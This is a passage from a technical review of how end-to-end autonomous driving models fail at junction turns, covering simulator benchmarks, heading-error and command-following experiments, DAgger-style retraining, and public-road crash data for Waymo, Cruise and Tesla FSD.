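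A model's pass rate depends partly on the controller, which turns a planned path into steering and braking. Gao and colleagues repeated 12 Odyssey turns that their policy had completed, this time using a controller like AlpaSim's. The policy completed only 6 of them, because the new controller followed each plan more strongly and made the car cut corners. With the same change, the policy completed 4 of 14 turns in which the car had previously run wide. All models on a simulator use the same controller, but it may suit some of them better than others.

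Models also receive different amounts of help with navigation. HUGSIM supplies only a command to turn or go straight, so Gao and colleagues gave garage the recorded path, from which it reads points ahead of the car. Without a route, garage lost the most on HUGSIM (29 percentage points), so its comparison there with models that received only a command is uneven.

Another weakness of HUGSIM is that it covers few places. UniAD passed about 60 percent of starts at places from two of HUGSIM's source datasets, but only 17 percent at the two places from nuScenes, the dataset it had trained on. Two places are too few to show that UniAD generally turns badly on nuScenes streets, but the gap shows how easily a different selection of streets could change its average.

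The pass rule is also debatable. On AlpaSim, it excludes up to a third of a model's turns, mainly because replayed vehicles drive into the car. Gao and colleagues recalculated the results under several stricter and looser rules, including one that allowed brief touches of the road edge and one that counted the excluded contacts as failures. The best model on each simulator stayed the same, and every model with a home benchmark still did best there.

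The benchmark's developers also entered their own policy, which came first on two of the three simulators. Its 76 percent on AlpaSim probably overstates its ability, because they used the AlpaSim test scenes to choose their training method. On Odyssey, they had already studied 26 of the 113 turns with this policy before they drew up the list. Without those turns, it still leads, passing 52 percent to garage's 41 percent. The policy's training drives also overlap with 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes. Compared with other models, it did not do measurably better on these scenes than on the rest, but the margin of error allows an advantage of up to 16 percentage points.

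These objections make the ranking of the models uncertain. They cast less doubt on the finding that released models fail many ordinary turns. That finding holds across three simulators and six designs and does not rely on Gao and colleagues' own policy.

### Left and right turns are still combined

LaWanle contains both left and right turns but does not give separate pass rates for them. Gao and colleagues report whether cars fail on the inside or the outside of a turn, but a car can cut the corner on a left or a right turn, so their results cannot show whether left turns are harder to steer than right turns.

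They provide their lists of turns, so other researchers could separate the left turns from the right turns. Any comparison would have to treat Odyssey's routes in Singapore separately, because traffic there keeps to the left. The samples would also be small. If Odyssey's 113 turns were independent and evenly divided between left and right, a pass rate of 40 percent in one direction would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The left and right rates would have to differ by about 18 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

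## Experiments on why turns fail and which training repairs them

Pass rates show that driving models fail many turns, but not why. In LaWanle, Gao and colleagues looked for causes by comparing runs of the same turn and interfering with the car or its plan. They then retrained a model to see which data improved its turning.

### Where good and bad runs separate

On HUGSIM, each turn has eight starts, which differ by half a metre in sideways position, 3 degrees in heading, 1 metre per second in speed or 15 metres in length of approach. Depending on the model, 23 to 41 percent of turns had both passing and failing starts, except for AutoVLA, where 69 percent did. The model and the junction are the same across these starts, so the result must depend on something in the run itself.

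The approach to the junction seldom determined whether a turn failed. Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts had a heading within 2 degrees of the starts that passed, and two in five of these still failed. Up to the junction entry, the failing run of a pair was further from the human driver's heading than the other run in 42 to 63 percent of pairs, which is close to chance. Five metres past the entry, it was further off in 82 percent of pairs.

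This suggests that the cause is a heading error that grows inside the junction. But comparing runs cannot establish this, because a car leaving the road for any other reason will also have the wrong heading.

### Turning the car by a few degrees

Gao and colleagues therefore changed the car's heading themselves. They chose turns that a model normally passes, rotated the car on the spot at the junction entry and let the model drive on. The table shows how many of these turns then failed.

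| Change at the junction entry | garage, AlpaSim | Gao and colleagues' policy, AlpaSim | WA-JEPA, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 6° towards the inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |
| 5 cm to the side, no rotation | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |

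A 4-degree rotation caused between a fifth and a third of the turns to fail on the side to which each model is sensitive. An uncorrected 4-degree error carries a car about 70 centimetres off its line over 10 metres.

Two controls support this reading. When Gao and colleagues reran the same software without changing anything, they reproduced the original run exactly, so random variation in the simulator cannot explain the failures. The 5-centimetre sideways shift tests whether any small disturbance would upset a model, and it caused 1 failure in 176 runs. But a rotated car soon drifts much further than 5 centimetres, so this control does not show that heading errors do more harm than position errors of a similar size.

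The harmful direction of rotation differs between models, which is evidence against a single mechanism. Before the runs, Gao and colleagues set a standard for what would count as evidence that heading errors cause failures. The inward rotation met this standard for their own policy but not for WA-JEPA, which failed only when the car pointed outwards. This may be because, when the camera images show that the car has turned, WA-JEPA's plan turns by more than the car did, which could add to an error instead of removing it.

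A brief planning mistake can produce the same kind of error. Gao and colleagues replaced the plan for half a second in the junction with one that aimed 1.8 metres too far towards the inside of the turn. This left the car 3 to 6 degrees off its heading but at most 10 centimetres out of position. The garage model then failed 6 of 16 turns and their own policy failed 11 of 27, while WA-JEPA failed none. When the replacement plan aimed too far outwards, garage failed 1 turn, their own policy 3 and WA-JEPA 9.

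### Correcting the plan

The reverse experiment started from failed turns. Each time the model made a plan, Gao and colleagues measured the angle between the car's heading and the human driver's path, then rotated the plan by that angle before it reached the controller. The median rotation was small, at 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. The Odyssey column covers 14 failed turns each from garage, WA-JEPA and Gao and colleagues' own policy, and the car had run wide in all of them.

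| Correction to each plan | garage, AlpaSim | Gao and colleagues' policy, AlpaSim | Three models, Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading error | 7 of 10 rescued | 9 of 19 | 20 of 42 |
| Heading error and sideways position | 6 of 10 | 9 of 19 | 17 of 42 |
| Same angle in a random direction | 0 of 10 | 2 of 19 | 1 of 42 |

In total, the heading correction rescued 36 of the 71 failed turns, and the random correction rescued 3. The random correction is a control, needed because almost any change might have made some failed turns succeed. Both corrections rotate the plans by the same amount, so the large difference shows that the heading correction helps because of the direction of its rotation.

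The correction is useful only for diagnosis, because a car on the road has no recorded human path to compare itself with. It also does not reveal the original mistake, since steering a car back towards the right line could rescue a turn whether the model had misjudged its heading, the kerb or the position of the exit. About half of the turns still failed with the correction.

A model might correct its heading too little because it reacts too late. To test this, Gao and colleagues rotated the car inwards and then withheld the model's new plans for up to a second. With the delay, almost no additional turns failed, and some that had failed without it passed. The timing of the first correction is therefore not the problem, but they could not determine what in the models makes the correction too small.

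### Other explanations

Gao and colleagues also tested several common explanations for failed turns by removing the supposed cause. As a control for each test, they made a change that should not matter, such as moving the starting position by 5 centimetres.

| Suspected cause | What they changed | Turns rescued | Rescued by the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command comes too late | Gave it 40 m before the junction | DrivoR 2 of 20, UniAD 0 of 19 | 0 of 20, 0 of 20 |
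| The route is inaccurate | Put its points on the human path | garage 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| The model plans too seldom | Made a new plan at every simulator step | garage 3 of 12, WA-JEPA 0 of 9 | 4 of 12, 0 of 9 |
| The car enters too fast | Capped its speed at the human driver's | Their own policy 5 of 17, DrivoR 1 of 7 | 1 of 20, 1 of 8 |

A more accurate route rescued half of garage's failed turns, but a trivial change rescued a third. Without the controls, the more accurate route would have seemed to have a strong effect.

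Entry speed is the only possible cause in the table that is still unresolved. The speed cap rescued five turns of Gao and colleagues' policy, but in four of them the car still strayed from its route's lanes. The samples are all small, so the tests can rule out a main cause but not a minor one.

Distance from the human path is a poor predictor of failure in turns. In failed turns, the car was typically only 23 to 52 centimetres from the human path, depending on the benchmark, when the policy made its first clearly wrong plan. In successful turns, the cars were typically 81 to 86 centimetres away. These results complicate the usual account of compounding error, in which a policy fails after drifting far from its training data, although the car's heading or speed could still be unfamiliar to the policy at a short distance from the path.

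### Models that disregard the command

A car can also steer smoothly but take the wrong exit. WA-JEPA often missed the turn on HUGSIM, so Gao and colleagues tested whether the navigation command affected its plan. At T-junctions, they changed the command from left to right and kept every other input the same. The end of WA-JEPA's plan moved by less than one degree, while the plans of UniAD and AutoVLA swung by about 80 degrees.

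The command reaches WA-JEPA's planner. The network combines it with the car's speed and other motion data and adds the result to eight internal vectors that represent the plan. These vectors then pass through twelve processing stages together with more than 12,000 others, which describe the camera images and an imagined future. After the last stage, changing the speed by 1 metre per second turns the plan by 2.5 degrees, but changing the command has no more effect than the random noise the model uses to generate plans.

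In 78 percent of the turns in NAVSIM's training set, the car's past motion already reveals the turn, so WA-JEPA could learn most of them without using the command. When Gao and colleagues set the command to "straight" in 300 test turns, WA-JEPA still followed the recorded turn in 279. Theory predicts that a model will learn this shortcut when the scene reveals the command. The shortcut is less reliable where the road offers a choice. On Odyssey, WA-JEPA reached the correct exit at 86 percent of junctions with only one possible route, but at 65 percent of those with several.

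DrivoR responds to the command mainly at low speed. At the HUGSIM junctions where it missed the turn, it typically arrived at 8.6 metres per second, and the command changed its plan by 15 degrees or more in only 1 percent of steps. Below 3 metres per second, the command did so in a quarter of steps. Gao and colleagues then fed the model a false speed of 2 metres per second on 110 missed turns. It turned in 63 of them and passed 33. When they instead slowed the car itself to 2.5 metres per second, it again turned in 63 but passed only 13, because it stalled or swung into the kerb. A model that follows its command may therefore still fail to steer through the turn.

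garage takes no command at all and instead reads three points on its route, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Without these points, it passed 7 to 29 percentage points fewer turns, depending on the simulator. On HUGSIM, it then went straight on or turned the wrong way from 39 percent of starts, compared with 3 percent with a route. The comparison is slightly unfair because the version without a route comes from an earlier stage of training. But going the wrong way is the error one would expect from a missing route, and less training alone would probably not produce so much of it.

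### A separate branch for each command

The branched form of conditional imitation learning, which Codevilla and colleagues introduced, makes the command harder to ignore. The command $c^k$ selects an output network $A^k$, which acts on the shared processing $J$ of the image $i$ and the car's speed $m$:

$$F(i, m, c^k) = A^k\big(J(i, m)\big)$$

Codevilla and colleagues also filled each training batch with equal numbers of examples for every command, so straight driving could not dominate the training.

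They compared this design with three others in CARLA, on 50 routes in the training town and 50 in a new one. A route counted as a success if the car reached its destination, at least a kilometre away, within the time limit.

| What the network receives | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% |
| The direction of the destination | 24% | 30% |
| The command as an ordinary input | 78% | 52% |
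| The command as a switch between branches | 88% | 64% |

Most of the gain came from giving the network a command. Giving it the direction of the destination barely helped, and the car eventually left the road to take a short cut. The branches added 10 to 12 points, or five or six routes out of 50, which could be chance in either town alone. The branched network also did better in a test with a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area. On a course with 14 junctions, it missed none, while the network with an ordinary command input missed 11 percent.

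Neither test separates results for left turns, right turns and straight crossings. Branches also need a short, fixed list of commands to switch between, so they cannot take a detailed route like garage's.

### Better commands and better examples

Changing the training data is another way to stop a network from ignoring its command. Wu and colleagues took 14,918 junction scenes from NAVSIM and worked out every direction the road allowed. For each direction, they scored 4,096 possible paths in NAVSIM's simple simulation. Where no human had driven the commanded direction, the best-scoring path replaced the human example. A model can then train on the same scene with several commands and a different correct answer for each.

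They retrained four models with 13,406 of these scenes and tested them on the remaining 1,512. A plan follows its command if it ends in a lane of the commanded route. The combined score is the average driving score, with plans that don't follow the command scored as zero. NaviHydra is Wu and colleagues' own model, which also learns to predict whether a path follows the command.

| Model | Commands followed | Driving score | Combined score |
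|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8% → 70.2% | 68.8 → 61.8 | 49.9 → 48.6 |
| Transfuser | 67.5% → 81.5% | 83.4 → 72.6 | 59.4 → 62.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6% → 74.8% | 91.4 → 88.3 | 63.8 → 66.5 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9% → 87.6% | 91.4 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 77.5 |

All four models followed more commands but drove worse. Wu and colleagues attribute the worse driving to the difficulty of turns, which is plausible because a model that used to go straight now attempts turns it can get wrong. For SSR, the decline in driving outweighed the gain in following commands. All these results come from four-second plans, so they do not show how many more turns the models would complete.

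The command may also be poor. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that random or wrong commands hardly changed Transfuser's NAVSIM score, and that removing the command slightly raised it. They blame the way datasets derive commands from the recorded path. A car that goes straight on at a roundabout first swings to one side, so it can be labelled "turn left". A driver who changes lanes early for a distant turn gets the label "go forward", which does not explain the lane change.

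Hua and colleagues replaced the command with 40 metres of route ahead of the car, plus instructions like those from a phone's navigation app. Transfuser's NAVSIM score rose from 84.0 to 85.5. The share of its plans that stayed on the drivable area rose from 92.8 to 94.5 percent, so the route may have helped mainly by showing where the road goes. NAVSIM barely penalises a missed turn, as the tests on recorded driving showed, so it can't be used to judge whether the model now takes the correct exit more often.

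### Training a policy on its own driving

The heading experiments suggest that models lack practice in correcting their own errors inside a junction. DAgger, the procedure that Ross and colleagues proposed, is meant to supply it:

1. Engineers train a policy on recordings of human driving.
2. The policy drives in a simulator, and the computer saves the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
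3. A teacher labels each saved state with what the car should do from there.
4. Engineers add the labelled states to the training data and retrain the policy.
5. The new policy drives, and the cycle repeats.

Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, write the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o(s)),\, y^*(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $o(s)$ is what the policy $\pi_\theta$ observes in state $s$, $y^*(s)$ is the teacher's label and $\ell$ measures the error. DAgger takes its states from $d_{\pi_\theta}$, the distribution of states that the policy itself reaches, whereas ordinary imitation learning has the same form but takes its states from human driving.

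In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues applied DAgger to openpilot, the lane-keeping model that cannot turn at junctions. They kept its image-processing network fixed and trained only 5 percent of the parameters. The teacher, a program with access to the map, drew a path from the car's current position back to the line that the human driver kept in the lane. The path rejoined that line within 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, using the shortest time that kept sideways acceleration below 4 metres per second squared. If the car was more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off, the teacher gave no path.

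The policy went through five such rounds, one in scenes from nuPlan and four in 719 AlpaSim scenes outside the test set. Collecting the data took about 28 hours on one GPU, and the final training took about one hour.

On AlpaSim, openpilot passed 19 percent of turns as released, 51 percent after training on human recordings and 76 percent after training on its own driving. From release to the final version, its pass rate also rose from 11 to 56 percent on Odyssey and from 3 to 47 percent on HUGSIM, although the policy never drove in either simulator during training.

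### What produced the gain

Gao and colleagues tested the two changes made in the last stage by removing each separately. Without the hand-written rules that adjust the car's speed, the policy's overall AlpaSim score fell by 0.12 out of 1, but the number of turns it passed did not change measurably. Without the teacher-labelled data, the share of turns it passed fell by 9 to 15 percentage points on every benchmark.

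On AlpaSim, that is less than the 25 points the last stage added. Part of the remaining gain may come from other states that the policy reached, for which the training only penalised plans that came too close to the road edge or other road users. In *Lao Siji*, training on these states raised the overall score considerably without the teacher's labels, but had no measurable effect when the labels were also used. The two kinds of data can partly replace each other, so removing only one understates how much the policy learned from its own driving.

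The gain on Odyssey came mostly from reaching more junctions. Before the last stage, the policy reached only 87 percent of the turns. On the turns it reached both before and after, its pass rate rose by only 2 points, with an interval from −8 to 13. On Odyssey, the training clearly improved whole drives but may not have improved the turns themselves.

*Lao Siji* gives separate results for left and right turns on AlpaSim. Training on the policy's own driving raised the average score by 0.30 in left-turn scenes, to 0.72, and by 0.38 in right-turn scenes. Across all scenes with turns, the car left its route in 3 scenes, down from 21, and left the road in 6, down from 14.

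The training did not improve timing. The policy caused front collisions in 15 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes both before and after the last stage, and it did not clearly improve in scenes with crossing traffic. In 31 of the 35 collisions for which the human driver's timing is known, the policy was ahead of the human's position at the same moment, typically by 2 seconds. The teacher's corrections changed only the car's path and never slowed it down, so the policy had no examples from which to learn to wait.

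### Practising recovery from a push

DAgger collects heading errors only as often as the policy makes them. To collect recovery data, researchers deliberately push the car off its line and record how it returns. Codevilla and colleagues had a human driver correct artificial steering errors during 12 minutes of a two-hour recording. Without those 12 minutes, the share of routes their branched network completed fell from 88 to 56 percent in the training town and from 64 to 22 percent in the new town.

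Gao and colleagues expected recovery data to help their policy too. At junctions, they pushed the car sideways or off its heading and had the teacher label the way back. They then trained the policy for another 12,000 steps, with a quarter of each batch drawn from the new data. As a control, they trained the original policy for the same number of extra steps without the new data.

The policy learned the behaviour it had been shown. When the car was pushed during 27 AlpaSim turns, the policy completed 23 without incident, compared with 14 for the control. On turns without a push, it did no better than the control on any benchmark, and on HUGSIM it passed 17 percentage points fewer turns (interval 6 to 27).

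This is probably because the policy learned to use the route input to find its way back, and that input was accurate in the recovery data. Shifting the route 1.75 metres sideways moves the policy's plan by about 67 centimetres, compared with 30 for the control. On Odyssey, the route is often metres outside the lane. Gao and colleagues checked 12 Odyssey turns that the original policy had driven cleanly. After training on recovery data, the policy drove only 2 of them cleanly with Odyssey's own route, but 11 with a route that followed the lane.

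The two studies may disagree because their baseline policies were trained differently. Without the 12 minutes of corrections, Codevilla and colleagues' network had few examples of recovery. Gao and colleagues' policy had already trained on its own mistakes and on about 70,000 human-driving frames altered to show the view from a shifted position.

### How a longer control removed an apparent gain

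To stop the policy from relying on the route, Gao and colleagues collected recovery data with faulty routes. In two out of three runs, they shifted the route by up to 3 metres and added small random errors, while the teacher still led the car back to the true lane. After training on this data, the policy followed a shifted route no more closely than the control did, and it still completed 21 of the 27 turns in which the car was pushed.

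It also seemed to turn better on Odyssey. Gao and colleagues trained one version with 18 rounds of faulty-route data and another with 4, each from three separately trained copies of their policy. The table shows the difference in Odyssey pass rate in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Compared with | Copies | 18 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy before the extra training | 3 | +8.2 (0.7 to 15.7) | +9.4 (1.4 to 17.9) |
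| Controls trained for 6,000 more steps | 3 | +9.0 (1.8 to 16.2) | +10.5 (3.1 to 17.9) |
| A control trained for 12,000 more steps | 1 | 0.0 (−8.3 to 8.6) | +5.1 (−4.4 to 14.6) |

The new versions had trained for 12,000 extra steps, but the controls in the second row had trained for only 6,000. When Gao and colleagues trained a control for the full 12,000 steps, it passed 9 percentage points more turns than the same copy's 6,000-step control. Neither new version was measurably better than this longer-trained control, so Gao and colleagues no longer attribute the gain to the faulty route.

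Faulty routes may still be useful despite the longer control's result. That control exists for only one of the three copies, and the interval for the version with 4 rounds includes a gain of 14 points. The Odyssey pass rate for the copy with the longer control was 57 percent before any extra training, 54 percent after 6,000 steps of control training and 60 percent after 12,000. The rate did not rise steadily with extra training, so differences of a few points between single training runs may be chance. None of the new versions improved turns on AlpaSim or HUGSIM, whichever control Gao and colleagues used.

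### Other ways to learn from the policy's own driving

Researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere have developed related methods that differ mainly in what corrects the policy. In *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025), expert guidance steers the policy towards good behaviour as it drives in the simulator, and the resulting drives become new training examples without a separate set of labels. Da Col and colleagues instead label the policy's unguided drives, as in DAgger. Their teacher is a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator without images, where it received the map and the positions of other road users. From each state the camera-based policy reaches, the teacher drives on for a few seconds, and its path becomes the label.

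The separate simulator saves a lot of computation because rendering camera images is the computationally intensive part. In a test where neither policy used images, Da Col and colleagues' method came within 5 percent of the teacher's score after 6,800 practice drives, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million.

They also compared several kinds of training on 441 AlpaSim scenes. The table gives the average scene score in percent for two camera-based models.

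| Training | LTFv6 | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| More imitation of human drives | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| RoaD's recovery mode | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 37.1 |

OPTED scored highest for both models. The comparison is a weaker test of RoaD, because the two models produce only one plan at a time, so Da Col and colleagues could use only the part of RoaD that guides a straying car back to the human driver's path. Plain imitation had opposite effects on the two models, which suggests that VaVAM gained mostly from adapting to the simulator's images and streets.

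The comparison gives each method one score over all scenes, so it cannot show whether either method fixes failures on turns. OPTED's teacher also labels speed, so a policy could in principle learn timing from it, but the evidence for this is mixed. The share of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 18.6 to 13.5 percent for VaVAM but rose from 10.2 to 23.4 percent for LTFv6. Da Col and colleagues explain the rise by noting that LTFv6 now drives further before a scene ends and that its distance between collisions is about the same as before.

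Some failures that look like weaknesses in training may come from the controller. When Da Col and colleagues limited how hard the controller could brake and steer at the same time, VaVAM's score after OPTED rose from 37.1 to 50.6 without retraining. Much of that gain probably came from fast roads, where VaVAM, which has no speed input, plans to drive too slowly and the controller makes the car swerve.

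*RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that a version of DAgger also improved SimLingo, a driving model tested in CARLA, especially on long routes and in unfamiliar conditions. Its expert, like the teacher in *Lao Siji*, steps in only where a recovery is possible. The method assumes that other cars will not react to the ego vehicle over the next few moments, so its corrections may be wrong at an unprotected left turn, where an oncoming driver may slow down to let the ego vehicle through or speed up to pass first.

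DAgger has improved several models, but the evidence that it improves turns comes only from openpilot, and the heading experiments cover only three models. Gao and colleagues never retrained openpilot's image-processing network in the simulator, so they do not know whether the policy undercorrects its heading because it detects the error poorly or because it responds too weakly. They could test this by giving the policy its exact heading error as an extra input. If it then completed the turns it now fails, the fault would lie in its perception.

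## Evidence from public roads

Researchers cannot rerun a crash on a public road and change one thing at a time, as they can in a simulator. Outsiders know only what police officers, companies and regulators write down about the crash. But these reports cover real traffic and weather, and commercial systems that outside researchers cannot test.

### Human crashes by manoeuvre

Between 2005 and 2007, the US road safety agency NHTSA collected data at crash scenes. Choi (2010) used this data in *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* to estimate what a car was doing when a crash became unavoidable. The sample represents about 2.2 million crashes.

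| Manoeuvre at the junction | Share of all crashes | Share of these junction crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 22.2% | 62% |
| Crossing | 12.6% | 35% |
| Turning right | 1.2% | 3% |

The category of each crash depends on the manoeuvre of the driver who made the critical error. A left turn into the path of an oncoming car therefore counts as a left-turn crash, even though the other car was going straight. The sample covers only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which a passenger vehicle needed towing. A car that hits a pedestrian during a slow right turn can often still be driven, so the sample may understate the share of right-turn crashes.

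Poor steering rarely causes human drivers to crash at junctions. Among junction crashes that investigators attributed to a driver, the driver failed to look properly in 44.1 percent, turned with a blocked view in 7.8 percent and misjudged a gap or speed in 5.5 percent. Poor control of the car accounted for 0.8 percent, compared with 15.9 percent of other crashes. Released driving models, by contrast, often leave the road or miss the turn in simulators.

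The typical error also depends on the manoeuvre. Choi links left turns to blocked views and misjudged gaps, and straight crossings to inattention and illegal manoeuvres. These classifications rely on the investigators' judgement, and Choi warns that they are subjective.

### Why crash shares are not risks

Left turns cause the most junction crashes, but that alone does not make them the riskiest manoeuvre. Risk is the number of crashes divided by the number of times drivers make the manoeuvre. If $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of left turns and straight crossings, the ratio of their risks is

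$$\frac{\text{risk}_L}{\text{risk}_S} = \frac{22.2}{12.6} \times \frac{n_S}{n_L}$$

If drivers cross straight at 80 percent of junctions and turn left at 10 percent, a left turn is 14 times as risky as a straight crossing. If they cross straight at 50 percent and turn left at 25 percent, it is 3.5 times as risky. The two risks would be equal only if left turns were 1.8 times as common as straight crossings, which is unlikely. Left turns are therefore probably riskier, but we cannot calculate how much riskier from the crash shares alone.

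Risk also varies with traffic. Counts of turning vehicles are a plausible measure of exposure for turn-related crashes, according to a Federal Highway Administration study. But the relationship between traffic volume and crashes differed among the study's three data sets and did not fit the standard model. A risk per turn estimated at one set of junctions may therefore be wrong for another.

### What happens in Waymo's crashes

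Waymo runs robotaxis without a human driver in several US cities and must report their crashes to NHTSA. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
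| An oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane | 4 |
| Another car turned left across the Waymo's path | 3 |
| A car or bicycle ran into the side of a Waymo at a junction | 3 |
| Two other vehicles collided and one then hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear responsibility | 4 |

Other people's mistakes caused most of these crashes. In the three left-turn crashes, a human driver turned in front of the Waymo. The reviewers attribute none of the 78 crashes to a Waymo misjudging a gap, but they do not say whether the three Waymos hit from the side were turning or going straight.

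One of the unclear cases was a right turn in Palo Alto, California. The Waymo stopped in the crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who had entered against a red light and rode into its side. Understanding AI suggests that the Waymo might have avoided the collision by continuing. The reviewers found that when Waymos made mistakes, they were usually too cautious, stopping in the wrong place or for too long. On a road, waiting too long can be worse than a time-out, because another driver may hit the car from behind.

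Crash counts for Los Angeles County show a similar pattern. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, counted 186 Waymo crashes there for the year to date. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of them and driving straight in 65. The other 39, or 21 percent, involved turns, lane changes and everything else. More than four in five of the 186 crashes caused no apparent injury.

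These figures do not give a crash rate for any manoeuvre. "Driving straight" includes travel between junctions, so the 65 crashes did not all happen during straight crossings. The locations are also redacted in the public reports, so outsiders cannot check the junction layouts.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles. It multiplies the human crash rate by this distance to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had. The table shows injury crashes for five of the eleven crash types, whoever was at fault.

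| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| From behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Junction collisions make up about 40 percent of the injury crashes expected with human drivers but only 8 percent of Waymo's. The table's closest measure of steering failures is single-vehicle crashes, which are also rare. The table leaves out errors that injure no one, such as mounting a kerb, so minor steering errors could be more common.

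Chance cannot explain the junction result. Waymo's count of 15 crashes has a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 25, which corresponds to a reduction of 94 to 98 percent if the human figure is exact. The human figure is adjusted upward because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach police records. Without this adjustment, about 275 junction crashes would be expected, and Waymo's 15 would still be 95 percent fewer. The comparison for crashes that set off an airbag has no such adjustment and also gives a 95 percent reduction, from 241 to 12.

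Waymo has an interest in a good result, but the underlying method has had outside review. An earlier comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Separately, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, estimated that Waymos had roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). That estimate does not give a separate figure for junctions.

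The junction category combines left turns, right turns and straight crossings, so it could hide poor performance on one of them. As a rough check, applying Choi's shares to the 404 expected crashes gives about 249 left-turn crashes. Typically only one of the two cars is turning left, so the human-driven car being compared with the Waymo would be the one turning in about half of these, or 125. Even if the Waymo was turning left in all 15 of its crashes, that would be 88 percent fewer.

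The same calculation gives about 7 crashes for human drivers turning right. If all 15 of Waymo's crashes had happened during right turns, its right-turn crash rate would be about twice the human one. That is unlikely but consistent with the published total. The calculation is approximate because Choi's shares are about twenty years old, cover the whole country and come from crashes in which a vehicle needed towing.

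### A recall after an unprotected left turn

Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, published a count of its unprotected left turns after one of them ended in a crash. On June 3, 2022, one of its driverless cars was turning left as another car approached at about 40 miles per hour in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the driverless car's system braked hard after predicting that the other car would turn right into its path. The other car went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise vehicle.

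This was a failure to predict other traffic rather than to steer. A safety feature called the reflexive planner caused the braking. Like the safety layers in the simulations, its performance depends on the accuracy of its predictions.

The police report put most of the blame on the other driver, but Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced its service area. On July 6 it installed new software with better predictions, then gradually brought the turns back. The recall covered 80 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) adds that NHTSA had suggested filing the case as a recall.

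Cruise reports one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. Because this is a single event, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is wide, from about 1 in 4.9 million to 1 in 22,000. The figure excludes other types of incident, so it is not the crash rate for all unprotected left turns. Without equivalent counts for right turns and straight crossings, it cannot show whether left turns were Cruise's weakest manoeuvre.

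Cruise concluded that the new software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision, but this tests the repair on only one event. By the rule of three described earlier, the company would have needed about 370,000 unprotected left turns without another such incident to show on the road that the rate had fallen below 1 in 123,560.

### Tesla's software at red lights and in turn lanes

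Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also steer a car through junctions, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA had found 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. The table uses the counts in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), and some complaints belong in more than one row.

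| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, or failing to stop fully or detect the signal correctly | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes in or after a turn, crossing a double yellow line, or trying to turn into a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane for straight traffic | 6 | 4 | 1 |

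Most of these alleged failures have little to do with judging gaps. Entering opposing lanes in a turn could be a steering error, and turning from the wrong lane could be an error in reading the road or planning the route. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car stopped completely, then set off again while the light was still red.

Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. As in the simulator tests, repeated failures at one junction may reflect something particular to it. A repair for one junction also provides little evidence about others.

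The counts cannot show how often FSD makes these errors. Most of the reports are allegations by drivers who chose to complain, and other drivers may have taken over in time and reported nothing. NHTSA also does not separate left turns from right turns.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla how many miles and days its cars had driven with FSD on and off, and how many times drivers had started the cars. It did not ask for the number of turns or junctions, so Tesla's answers would make it possible to calculate a rate per mile but not per left turn.

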